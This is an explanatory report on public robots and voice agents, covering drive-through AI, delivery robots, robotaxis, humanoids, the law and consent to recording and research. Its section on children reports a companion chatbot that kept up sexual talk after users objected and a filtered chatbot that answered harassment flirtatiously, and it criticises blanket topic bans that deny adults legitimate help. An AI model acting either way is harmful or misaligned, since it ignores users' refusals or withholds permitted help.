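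Taco Bell responded to the problems by reconsidering where to use the AI. Its chief digital officer, Dane Mathews, suggested that employees might do better at busy restaurants with long queues, and planned to advise branches on when to monitor the system and step in. The company has since expanded it from more than 500 restaurants to over 890, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*. McDonald's ended a drive-thru AI trial with IBM at more than 100 restaurants in 2024, according to Morris's *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* (2024). PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) reports that the company will start using a new system, with accuracy above 90%, in its American restaurants in 2027.

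Employees now have to step in less often. In 2025, mystery shoppers (people paid to pose as customers) made 120 visits to three chains that used voice AI. According to The Next Web, employees intervened in 3% of orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers made another 120 visits, with Burger King in place of Bojangles. The AI took at least part of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 of those orders alone, so a person had to help with about 16%.

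Such counts depend on the definition of help. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites a much lower figure for the same three chains, where the AI completed only 40% of orders without an employee. The trend within one company is easier to interpret. At Checkers & Rally's, whose AI takes 1.1 million orders a month, the number of orders that needed a crew member fell by half between January and December 2026.

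The AI is also about as accurate as the people it replaces at the speaker. Intouch Insight found that 90.8% of orders were correct on visits to restaurants with voice AI, compared with 89.3% across all 13 chains in its main study. But nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order to the AI, and 21.7% found the exchange difficult. Mystery shoppers want to complete an order, so these results are weak evidence of how the systems handle pranks or abuse.

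Employees are still exposed to some of the abuse. A crew member who listens to every order, as in the restaurants that de Jong and colleagues visited, also hears any customer who shouts at the machine. An employee who takes over from the machine may have to calm a customer annoyed by the software. Operators should count this as a drawback of the system, even if the orders are correct.

### When the user may be a child

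A talking agent in public usually can't find out a speaker's age. An online service can ask people to log in, but a drive-through microphone picks up whoever is in the car, including children. Preschoolers were also common among visitors to the guide robot in Osaka.

An agent could guess a person's age from their voice or height, but some guesses would be wrong. If 200 of every 1,000 users are children and the agent recognises 90% of them, it will treat 20 children as adults. Treating an adult as a child usually causes irritation, but treating a child as an adult could expose them to sexual or dangerous material. An agent that cannot verify age should start with behaviour that is safe for a child, however old the user seems.

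*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analyses roughly 800 complaints in app reviews of Replika, a chatbot people use as a friend or partner. Of these, 177 (22%) were about sexual behaviour that continued after the user had shown discomfort, and 106 (13%) were about unwanted exchanges of photos. The figures cover only people who complained, so they can't show how common the problem was among all users. But if adults who objected could not make the chatbot stop, a child who doesn't understand what is happening has even less chance. A public agent should never start or join in sexual talk, and should drop any subject as soon as the user objects.

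Filtering out abusive words does not ensure that a chatbot responds well to harassment. One of the chatbots that Cercas Curry and Rieser tested was trained on online discussions after researchers had removed every message containing an abusive word, but 44% of its replies to harassment could still pass for flirting. When a user mentioned watching pornography, it answered, "Please tell me more about that!" Every word of that answer is harmless, so the software has to check a reply together with the message before it.

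Child-safe defaults also restrict adults. An agent that refuses every question about sex can't tell a woman where to buy emergency contraception, and one that won't discuss violence is a poor guide to a war museum. Blocking topics can also insult people by treating sincere questions as harassment. "Are you gay?" was one of the harassing prompts in the 2019 study, but a teenager might ask it sincerely, and a visitor might ask for directions to a gay bar.

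Operators can reduce this problem by limiting how the agent discusses a subject instead of banning the subject. The woman needs the location of the nearest open pharmacy, and overhearing that answer would not harm a child. The museum guide can say that a bomb killed 40 people without describing their injuries. Adults who want more detail can ask staff or use their phones.

How much adults lose from child-safe defaults depends on the agent's job. A drive-through customer loses almost nothing, because ordering a burger doesn't require an adult conversation. Adults using a general-purpose assistant in a library lose more, so a librarian could switch on a fuller version for those who ask. The defaults should also cover rudeness. A child may repeat a swear word just to hear the reply, and a lost child may shout, so the agent should answer calmly and still let the person reach a human.

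## Incident records from delivery robots, robotaxis and humanoids

Public records of robots on streets seldom show how often incidents happen, because they list collisions, arrests and fires but not the trips on which nothing happened. Ten injuries a year would be alarming for a fleet that made 1,000 deliveries but low for one that made ten million. Checkers & Rally's, by contrast, can work out how often its drive-through AI needs an employee's help because it knows how many orders the system takes.

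### What gets into the record

In early September 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed several delivery robots crowding the pavement. Their operator, Coco, blamed a deployment error that made the robots change route simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). The company apologised and said it had cleared the robots within minutes and fixed the routing. Its explanation is plausible, but only Coco has the logs needed to check how often such clusters form when nobody is filming. Earlier that year, a Coco robot and a Serve Robotics robot each ran into a bus shelter, and only one of the crashes was caught on camera.

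Operators tend to publish rates that measure their own success. Serve told investors in 2025 that its robots completed about 99.8% of deliveries. That figure doesn't measure how the robots affect people on the pavement, because a delivery counts as completed even if the robot forced a wheelchair user into the road on the way.

Viral videos also introduce errors. In September 2026, several showed a woman in central Philadelphia blocking an Uber Eats robot and labelled her a "robophobe". Commenters were appalled that she would hold up life-saving medicine. Dooling (2026), in *No, Uber robots are not delivering medicine*, pointed out that these robots don't carry medicine. People still repeated the claim a month later, when police arrested a woman for doing the same thing.

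### The Philadelphia arrest

Robots made by Avride have carried Uber Eats orders in parts of Philadelphia since March 2026. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, began standing in front of them whenever she met one and had time. In PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026), she said she wasn't sure how many times she had done it. Police became involved only once, so a count based on arrests would record months of protest as one incident.

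On 14 October, Marvin was leaving a flu-shot appointment when she saw a delivery robot and stepped into its path. Police responded at about 1:16 pm to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot", according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). Criminal mischief in Pennsylvania usually means damaging property, but Marvin was just standing there. She said she had been there "quite a long time" when officers asked her to let the robot finish its delivery. She refused repeatedly while a small crowd watched. The officers then handcuffed and arrested her and issued a violation notice for disorderly conduct.

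Marvin told CNN that she protests because she believes the robots take income from delivery workers, make pavements more hazardous and threaten privacy with their cameras (Blanton, 2026, *Was a Philadelphia woman arrested for blocking a delivery robot?*). She typically holds a robot up for 10 to 15 minutes, leaves room for pedestrians and talks to passers-by about her concerns. Some support her, while others object that somebody has paid for the food. She hadn't expected to be arrested, and said that she was impeding a machine rather than people.

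Marvin, who once taught a course on freedom of expression, argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects her demonstrations. KYW Newsradio's *Retired Penn professor arrested for blocking delivery robot* (2026) reported on 18 October that she intends to fight the ticket. At the end of the month she was still promising to block more robots, according to Sottile's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026).

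Her constitutional argument may not succeed, because American courts generally allow the authorities to keep pavements passable as long as they don't single out a particular message. But Pennsylvania's law, which classes delivery robots as pedestrians, also requires them to yield to people, as Blanton notes, so the robot had no right of way over Marvin for the police to enforce. One form of disorderly conduct under state law is creating a hazard by an act that serves "no legitimate purpose". If the court applies that test, it will have to consider why she was standing there.

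### Whether the protest was abuse

Researchers who interviewed children in the Osaka mall defined robot abuse partly by its repetition. Marvin has blocked robots for months, so by that measure her behavior is like that of the children who tormented Robovie 2. But there is no report of her hitting or insulting a robot, and her complaint is about the companies that run them. Wilkins quotes her objecting to the "ruthless way that rich corporations are casting aside human workers".

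In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale (2024) argues that machines aren't the kind of thing that can have rights, and that the closest analogy to robot rights is the rights of corporations. If so, Marvin did not wrong the robot by blocking it, and the interests at stake were those of the companies and their customer. That only partly supports her remark about impeding a machine, because a customer was waiting for lunch. A late lunch is a small harm, though, and lawful strikes and pickets often cause larger ones.

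Judging obstruction by its effect on people is more useful than deciding whether it counts as abuse, and an operator can respond to Marvin without settling that question. The robot should stop, try the other side once if there is room, and alert a remote operator after about a minute. The operator can ask her through the speaker whether something is wrong. If Marvin says she is protesting, the operator can turn the robot round and send the customer a courier or a refund.

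If a blocked order costs $30 and Marvin blocks three robots a week, giving way to her costs less than $5,000 a year. If a hundred people did the same, it would cost nearly $500,000 a year, and the company might reasonably ask the city to intervene. But the company would then be in a political dispute about who may use the pavement, which better robot behaviour could not settle. Calling the police about one person makes more sense if that person damages the robot or threatens or traps somebody.

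### When the robot is the obstruction

Marvin's complaint about hazards is better supported than the rumour about medicine. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a road when a Starship robot waiting to cross blocked the dropped kerb she needed. She was stuck in the road as the lights changed. The university paused the trial. A video from West Hollywood in September 2025 showed a Serve robot cutting in front of a man on a mobility scooter, who then collided with it.

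Ackerman's case might never have entered a collision database, because the robot didn't hit her. Operators could record such cases by logging every time a robot stands on a dropped kerb for more than five seconds or stops close to someone who uses a wheelchair. They could then publish the total per 1,000 trips. Software would miss some cases and flag some harmless ones, but a city could still compare companies and see whether a change to the robots had helped.

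Toronto didn't wait for such data before banning delivery robots from its pavements in December 2021, largely because of concerns about accessibility. Pennsylvania's 2020 law, by contrast, allows robots that weigh up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) before loading, seven times as much as the robots Pelikan and colleagues filmed in England. A pedestrian couldn't lift a robot that heavy out of the way if it blocked a dropped kerb.

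Police can have as much trouble as anyone else moving a robot. In Arizona, a DoorDash robot called Dot rolled into the middle of a police tactical operation while making a delivery. Officers repeatedly ordered it to leave and set off a stun grenade before they contacted the company, according to Moritz in *DoorDash Food Delivery Robot Refuses to Leave SWAT Scene*. A technician then loaded it onto a truck. The robot may have had no way to recognise the order, although the title describes a refusal.

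Emergency services need to be able to stop or move a robot in a public place without first finding the company that runs it. A large button would be quick, but pranksters could press it. A phone number on the robot that reaches a remote operator within seconds is harder to misuse, and it would also have helped Ackerman.

### Robotaxis with people inside

Marvin could say that she was only impeding a machine, because nobody was in it. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car wouldn't drive at them, so she had to wait until they left. A human driver might have edged forward, sounded the horn or shouted. The game theory of cautious machines explains why the car was easy to block, but the consequences fell on a passenger who had no say in how it behaved.

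People also stop robotaxis for political reasons. In San Francisco in 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. An organiser told Connecticut Public (2023) that the group wasn't against technology. Some of the anger at the cars was a response to obstructions they had already caused. California allowed Cruise and Waymo to offer rides around the clock that August, and within weeks one driverless car had sunk into wet cement, nearly a dozen had blocked streets after a concert, and a Cruise car carrying a passenger had collided with a fire engine.

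Other attacks have destroyed vehicles. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo in February 2024 and set it on fire. During protests over immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several more, and Waymo suspended its service in the area. The cars may have been attractive targets because they were expensive and covered in cameras, and had no driver to get hurt.

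The car, the remote operator and the passenger have different options in each kind of incident.

| What happens | Car | Remote operator | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody stands in front | Stops, keeps outsiders from opening the doors, and reverses if the way is clear | Speaks to the passenger, suggests another route, calls the police | Usually safest inside, calling for help |
| A crowd breaks windows or starts a fire | Stays still if people are close, and lets the passenger out | Calls emergency services and keeps other cars away | Gets out if staying is more dangerous, above all in a fire |
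| A child runs into the road | Brakes, and steers away if there is room | Can't react in time, but can call an ambulance | Can't react in time, but can help the child afterwards |

Waymo's remote operators answer questions from the car and can propose a path, but the car's software still does the driving. They can't force the car through a crowd, and they shouldn't be able to. They are most useful when they see a problem developing and act before the car is surrounded. After the first report of a fire, an operator can stop sending cars to that street, which protects passengers better than anything a trapped car can do.

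A passenger who feels threatened should be able to reach a person immediately, without waiting for software to classify the situation as serious. The car could also alert an operator itself if somebody has stood in front of it for 20 seconds with a passenger inside, and the operator should then ask whether the passenger is all right. If the car is empty, the operator can wait. Fifteen minutes is a long time for a passenger to be shut in a car with strangers outside, whereas the same delay to a delivery robot makes a meal late.

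When a child runs into the road, the severity of a collision depends largely on the car's speed and how soon it brakes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that, by its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14.

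The comparison depends on the company's own model of how a human would have driven, including how fast they would have approached. Many careful drivers slow down near a school at drop-off time because they expect children to appear. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers 8 metres in about a second, which leaves no time to bring in a remote operator, so the safest time to act was before the child was visible. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation, partly into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school area.

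There are usable rates for self-driving car crashes, unlike for most pavement incidents. American rules require companies to report many of these crashes, and Waymo publishes the distance its cars travel. Researchers analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025, and estimated that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash reports, and the distance is large enough to make the difference convincing.

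These statistics leave out most of what happened to the woman in San Francisco. Two men stopped her car and frightened her, but the incident doesn't count against the car's safety record because there was no crash. A company could publish how many rides per million end with a passenger asking for help because of someone outside the car, and how long those passengers wait for it. Such figures would show whether harassment is rare or something a woman traveling alone at night should expect.

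### Security robots and humanoids

Records of attacks on security robots go back further, though they are mostly isolated stories. In April 2017, police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man who had allegedly knocked over a Knightscope robot (Reisinger, 2017). The man was allegedly drunk, and the robot went back on patrol with scratches, according to *Robot assaulted by drunk man helps arrest him* (Kirkpatrick, 2017). The robot weighed well over 100 kilograms, so the outcome would have been much worse if it had landed on the man or on a child beside him.

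A year earlier, a robot of the same type had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre. His parents said it knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him and he had run into it. Designers need to prepare for both kinds of collision, since toddlers run into things.

Two-legged humanoids have caused several widely shared scares. At a festival in China in February 2025, a Unitree H1 lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and security staff pulled it back. At a half-marathon for robots in Beijing that April, one robot hit a railing just after the start and its operator fell over. In March 2026, staff at a hotpot restaurant in California struggled to restrain a dancing humanoid that was scattering tableware. The restaurant said that staff had moved the robot too close to a table at a guest's request, and that it hadn't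 malfunctioned.

The restaurant's explanation makes the incident more worrying for a designer, because the robot could have been working as intended and still have hit somebody. A customer wanted a better view, an employee wanted to please, and no one was abusive. If a dancing robot checked the space around it before each routine and stopped when anything came within reach of its arms, safety would not depend on the guest and the waiter recognizing the danger.

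Such videos can't show how often humanoids hurt people. Nobody publishes the number of hours humanoids spend near the public, and a clip of a robot attacking a crowd attracts more viewers than one of a robot operating without incident. "Attack" may be the wrong word for the festival incident, because a robot that trips and takes quick steps to recover can look as if it is charging at someone.

The danger from a falling H1 can be estimated by treating the robot as a stiff pole that pivots at its base. An H1 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 47 kilograms. As it topples, its centre of mass drops by about 0.9 metres, which releases 47 × 9.8 × 0.9, or roughly 415 joules. Its top hits the ground at a speed of √(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 metres per second squared) and L is the height. That is about 7.3 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour.

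A smaller humanoid 1.3 metres tall and weighing 35 kilograms would release about 220 joules, a little over half as much. Real robots bend at the joints and may catch themselves, so these figures describe a worse fall than is typical. But they show why a humanoid needs more room than a wheeled robot of the same weight. People need to be at least 1.8 metres away on both sides of a 1.8-metre robot that might fall either way, which takes up nearly the whole width of a four-metre corridor.

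The usual emergency stop cuts the power. This makes a wheeled robot safer in most situations, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may collapse onto the person who pressed the button. To shut down safely, it has to sit or kneel first, which takes time and may be impossible while children are hanging on to it. A robot with a wide, heavy base is therefore often safer in a crowd.

### What designers have to foresee

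EU law already requires manufacturers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of their machines as well as intended use. The Machinery Directive defines such misuse as use not intended in the instructions but "which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive from 20 January 2027, keeps the duty and the definition.

After a decade of research in malls and on pavements, much of how people behave around robots is readily predictable. A manufacturer could hardly claim surprise when a child bends a robot's arm or an adult picks up its microphone.

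Standing in front of a robot, as Marvin did, is less clearly misuse in the legal sense, because a bystander isn't using the machine. This may matter little in practice, because the regulation also protects "exposed persons", meaning anybody in the area where a machine could hurt them, so the manufacturer must consider bystanders either way. It is harder to say how far the regulation covers deliberate attacks. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. This requirement plainly applies to hacking, and arguably to blinding a robot's sensors, but it doesn't oblige manufacturers to make delivery robots fireproof.

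Manufacturers must first design out dangers, then add protection against whatever remains, and only then rely on warnings. This order suits public robots because passers-by never see the manual. A covered joint protects a four-year-old who can't read a "Do not touch" label. The regulation also requires self-driving mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and stop the machine or send it to a safe position. Robotaxis fall under separate rules for vehicles.

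People who get hurt will also find it easier to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. A company that has logged hundreds of children grabbing a robot's arm would struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen another child doing the same. This gives companies a reason to make the arm safer, but it could also tempt them to keep fewer logs.

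Technical standards turn these duties into specific tests. They are usually voluntary, but if a manufacturer follows a standard the EU has formally recognised, its product is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The main international standard for robots used near the public has been ISO 13482, published in 2014 for "personal care" robots, such as mobile servants and machines that carry people. ISO has since worked on a revision that covers service robots more generally.

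The 2014 edition predates the current humanoids. A standard written for robots that can stop safely by switching off doesn't suit a machine that has to keep its balance. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, for robots that actively stabilise themselves. It is meant for industrial sites, where an employer can train the workers and keep everyone else out. A manufacturer that wants to put the same humanoid in a shopping mall will have to make its own case that the robot is safe when a child pushes it.

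## Consent to be approached, recorded and studied

Consent in a public place covers four separate things: sharing the space with an agent, letting it address or touch you, letting it record you, and taking part in research. Someone who happily asks a guide robot for directions may object to a company keeping the video, and a commuter who ignores cameras may hate it when a machine greets him. Safety testing doesn't settle these questions, because a robot can pass every safety test for a shopping mall and still film shoppers, call out to them and use their reactions as research data.

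| What the person may agree to | What counts as agreement | What refusing looks like | Can they refuse and stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the space | Usually nothing the person does, because the owner or the city decides | Keeping away, complaining, protesting | Rarely |
| Letting the agent speak to or touch them | Walking up and speaking; for touch, a clear yes | Turning away, silence, "No, thanks" | Yes, if the agent takes the hint |
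| Letting it record them | A choice made after learning who keeps the recording and why | Covering their face or the camera, asking for deletion | Seldom, because the camera is already running |
| Taking part in research | An informed yes that they can take back | Declining an interview, asking researchers to remove their data | Yes, if somebody asks them |

Operators usually get permission to use a shared space from whoever manages it. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes getting written permission from a business improvement district before putting robotic rubbish bins on a New York plaza. When the robots were temporarily moved to a traffic island with a subway entrance and pharmacies nearby, many people complained. People who need the subway have to walk past the robot, whereas someone drinking coffee on a plaza can change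 tables. Where people have no other route, the manager's permission is not a good substitute for their own, and the operator should keep part of the space or some hours of the day free of robots.

Refusing a conversation is easier, as long as the agent doesn't speak first. One visitor to the church feared that the talking head would speak to them first. Touch needs clearer consent than conversation does. For example, a child who grabs a robot's hand hasn't agreed to let the robot grip back.

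Recording is the hardest of the three to refuse. In New York, 14 people raised privacy concerns about the cameras on the robot bins, although the interviewer had asked only open questions. One called the camera "kind of intrusive and perhaps non-consensual". Most people didn't notice two other cameras, which Bu and colleagues had mounted high on a coffee shop wall. Commercial robots can record on a much larger scale. Blair and colleagues cite the head of Diligent Robotics as saying that the company had collected 140 terabytes of data from its Moxi robots in hospitals.

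### Signs and notices

The church team gave up filming because asking every visitor for informed consent would have made the conversations unnatural. Instead, they put an A2 sign (about 42 by 59 centimetres) next to the robot. It explained how they were observing people, what data they were collecting, and that they processed all sensor data locally. Some visitors only read the sign, and others didn't wait for them to finish reading.

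Blair and colleagues blame the sign's complicated wording for people walking away, but those who read about the study and left may have been refusing to take part, as the sign was meant to allow. Nobody asked them why they left. The researchers add that there would be no sign outside a research project, but that is doubtful for any robot that records people in Europe, where companies also have to give notice.

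In the Osaka mall, Koike and colleagues told users about the video in instructions beside the robot and treated this as consent. Visitors had to come close to read the instructions, and a camera could already have filmed them by then. The study also included people who only stopped to look. The robot sent visitors' speech to Google's speech recognition service, and agreeing to be filmed doesn't obviously cover that.

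At the airport, Brown and colleagues wore signs with a camera symbol and the words "recording for research", and put a similar sign on the robot. They held their cameras in plain view and turned them away from anyone who seemed uncomfortable. None of the many hundreds of passers-by asked about the recording or wanted to withdraw. Perhaps few of them minded, but some may not have seen the signs or may have had too little time before their flights to object.

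Signs on moving robots are especially hard to read. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second and a robot approaching at 1.5 cover the last 3 metres between them in about a second, which is long enough to recognise a camera symbol but not to read a paragraph. The robot should therefore carry a large symbol and the operator's name, with the details on a website or a fixed board. Liang and colleagues advise researchers to keep checking that people can see the signs, and to move any that they can't.

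### Asking before or afterwards

The main argument for prior consent is that people can't prevent something that has already happened. Asking someone for consent after a robot has startled them gives them a say over the recording but doesn't undo the fright. *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025), a Norwegian study of people's views of social robots in public, shows that prior consent can work. Every participant learned about the aims, procedures and risks beforehand and could withdraw at any time. This approach suits a study of what people think of a robot after trying it.

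Signed consent in advance suits a study of spontaneous behaviour much less well. A person who has just signed a form about how pedestrians react to robots will be looking out for a robot, and few people who have signed a form about robot abuse would then kick one, even if they otherwise would have. Even a poster can change who takes part. Bu, Bremers and colleagues avoided flyers because flyers might keep some people away from the plaza or attract people who came only for the robots.

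Researchers shouldn't skip consent just because asking for it would spoil a study. Under American research rules, an ethics board can waive or alter consent only if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the change doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Filming a cleaning robot from a few metres away could meet these conditions, but programming a robot to block people running for a train probably couldn't, because the researchers would be causing the harm. Brown and colleagues point out that they were studying the airport's own robots, so their research added only observers and cameras. The New York team had more to justify because it also brought the robots.

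That team asked for consent after each encounter. They recorded people's spoken agreement and asked permission to use any footage of them. They didn't collect signatures, because a signed form would have been the only record linking a person to the study. The interviewer waited until the encounter was clearly over, partly to avoid revealing to others who was behind the robots.

Asking afterwards misses many people. The New York robots had an interaction about every two minutes, too many for the interviewer, who spoke to 65 individuals or groups. People who dislike robots may also leave sooner. If 20 of 100 people object to the recording, and an interviewer reaches half of those who don't object but only a quarter of those who do, the interviewer will talk to 45 people, of whom five object, and would conclude that 11% object, when 20% do. Bu, Bremers and colleagues recommend having at least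 two interviewers and approaching people who seem to avoid the robot. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, researchers interviewed 21 people who had looked at the robot and left, as well as 24 who had engaged with it.

People who agree to interact with a robot haven't necessarily agreed to interact with its hidden operator. In New York, bystanders occasionally chatted to the operators about the robots without knowing who they were. The operators couldn't pretend not to know who owned the robots. After consulting the university's ethics office, the team decided that the operators would say the robots belonged to a university study and offer to answer questions later. That is a reasonable minimum for any Wizard of Oz study in public.

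Researchers generally don't ask for consent from people who merely walk through a recording. For *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), a study of robotic benches, the researchers got consent for interviews and blurred the identifiable features of passers-by. That team, the New York team and the team that built the peephole robot all appeal to the conventions of field research. Those conventions show that researchers accept the practice, but none of the three teams asked the passers-by.

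Blurring faces protects people in a published clip, but friends can still recognise a voice or a coat, and the original recording may still show their faces. Liang and colleagues suggest blurring faces before transferring files from the robot, which leaves fewer clear copies. They also advise giving the public a way to contact the researchers and have their data removed. This only works if people know they were filmed and researchers can find every copy. The New York team shares its recordings with other researchers on request, so those researchers would also have to delete their copies.

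### Children and parents

Nearly three in ten of the people Koike and colleagues recorded seemed to be in preschool or elementary school, so they were probably too young to understand a notice about research. A parent standing beside a child can read the notice for both of them, but a four-year-old often reaches the robot first, and by then the camera may have filmed the child.

Requiring a parent's permission in advance would also exclude the unsupervised children whom researchers of robot abuse most need to observe. Researchers can still avoid collecting most of these children's personal data. For example, they can count how often children block a robot by recording positions and movements, without faces or voices. Researchers should find a parent before interviewing a child, however, because an interview involves a stranger questioning the child.

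American research rules normally require a parent's permission to study a child, and the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. Studies that only observe public behaviour can be exempt, but with children the exemption doesn't apply if the researchers take part in the activity they are observing. A researcher who steers a robot towards children is probably taking part.

The American children's privacy law, COPPA, requires companies to get parental consent before an online service aimed at children under 13 collects their personal information, including voice recordings. The law can cover an internet-connected talking toy, but it usually doesn't cover a delivery robot for the general public unless the operator actually knows that it is collecting a child's data. In the EU, operators who record without consent must give particular weight to children's interests.

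A parent's agreement shouldn't override a child's refusal to interact. If an adult encourages a child to greet the robot and the child hides behind the adult's legs, the robot should stop talking to the child, even if the adult persists.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings of identifiable people, even when the recordings are made in the street. Blair et al. and Brown et al. both note that people can't generally expect privacy in public. This may determine whether an ethics committee requires individual consent, but the GDPR still applies to the recording. Brown et al. also registered their data collection and followed data protection law.

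Consent is only one possible legal basis for recording. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, walking into an area marked as monitored doesn't count as consent, so a notice like the one in Osaka normally wouldn't be enough to obtain it. Companies tend to rely on "legitimate interests" instead. They need a genuine purpose, the recording must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people they record must not outweigh it. A delivery robot that uses an image to avoid a pedestrian and immediately discards it should pass this test easily. Keeping the image for months to train a new model is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. Universities can often rely on their public task of doing research.

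An operator that doesn't need consent to record people must still tell them about the recording and consider their objections. In December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on body cameras that ticket inspectors wore on Stockholm's public transport. It held that the operator must inform people when it records them, but can put the essentials on a sign and the rest elsewhere. A delivery robot is in a similar position because it also brings the camera to the person.

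Recognising faces is much harder to justify. The GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or a narrow exception applies. A European mall therefore couldn't simply keep a database of faces so that its robot would recognise children who had kicked it.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has also required companies that supply AI systems for direct interaction with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An AI voice at a drive-through needs to identify itself as AI. A robot is obviously a machine, but people may not be able to tell whether software or a remote operator is speaking through it. The Act doesn't require the company running the robot to disclose a remote operator, although data protection law may require it to explain who is watching. The simplest solution is to announce every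 handover between the AI and a person.

The Act also restricts software that infers emotions or intentions from people's faces, voices or other biometric data. A robot that scans a face to predict whether someone is about to attack it could fall under this rule, but one that only reads typed insults would not. Inferring workers' or pupils' emotions from such data has been illegal since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, so a shop robot that infers customers' emotions from their faces must not do the same with staff.

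Other uses of emotion recognition, including on customers, count as high-risk, as does remotely identifying people by their biometric data. The EU has postponed the main requirements for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on them has applied since August 2026, as planned. Since February 2025, the EU has barred police from using live facial recognition in public, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a missing child.

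Britain's data protection law remains close to the GDPR, but the AI Act doesn't apply there. A robot in the British church would have to follow the recording rules but not the additional EU rules on disclosure.

### American law

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, and people can generally film whatever is visible from a public pavement. Recording sound is more restricted, because several states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Two people talking quietly on a bench may therefore have a better claim to privacy than someone shouting at a robot.

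Illinois has the strictest rules on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a company that violated the law with 10,000 customers could owe between $10 million and $50 million.

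Two customers in Chicago sued the delivery companies Coco and Serve on 9 October 2026. They allege that the robots' cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) captured measurements of customers' faces and hands as they collected their orders (Heather, *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*, 2026). The complaints also allege that the companies use the data to train AI, and that Coco shared it with OpenAI (Tech Times UK, *Food Delivery Robots Accused of Scanning Faces and Hands*, 2026). Both companies dispute the allegations, and the defence called them "frivolous" (TechRadar, *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*).

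Much will depend on what the sensors measured. A robot can detect a person two metres ahead without mapping that person's face. In a 2024 case against Meta, a federal appeals court held that face measurements fall outside the Illinois law if they can't identify anyone, though a state court doesn't have to follow that ruling. If the robots' scans do count as face scans under the law, the companies could ask customers for a release in the ordering app. They couldn't get one from everybody on the pavement, so the only practical way to comply would be to stop scanning the faces of passers-by.

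Disclosure rules also vary by state. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. California's 2019 bot law applies to online deception connected with sales or elections, so it wouldn't cover a robot talking to people in a shop. An operator in several states could handle these differences by telling people everywhere that they are dealing with AI.

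### Footage that reached the police

A person who agrees to a robot using its camera for navigation may not expect the police to see the recording. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* describes how two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Los Angeles in 2023 and were later convicted. A Serve employee emailed the video to the police in March. 404 Media says Serve sent it proactively, while Serve says the police had asked for footage. The company uploaded footage again in July in response to a subpoena.

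Serve told 404 Media that it routinely deletes camera footage unless there are compelling safety or security concerns. But its privacy policy gave no retention period and focused on customers, although the robots mostly film other people. The police state in Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"* (2023) that robot delivery companies provide footage only when the companies are victims of a crime. That statement describes past practice and doesn't stop detectives from requesting more footage.

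Police have already used robotaxi footage of crimes against other people. Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and fleeing, and published it to help identify the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Police in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had obtained warrants for Waymo footage by 2023. These uses can help victims such as the pedestrian, who had a strong interest in the police finding the driver. A request for one clip also exposes far fewer people than a request for everything filmed in a neighbourhood.

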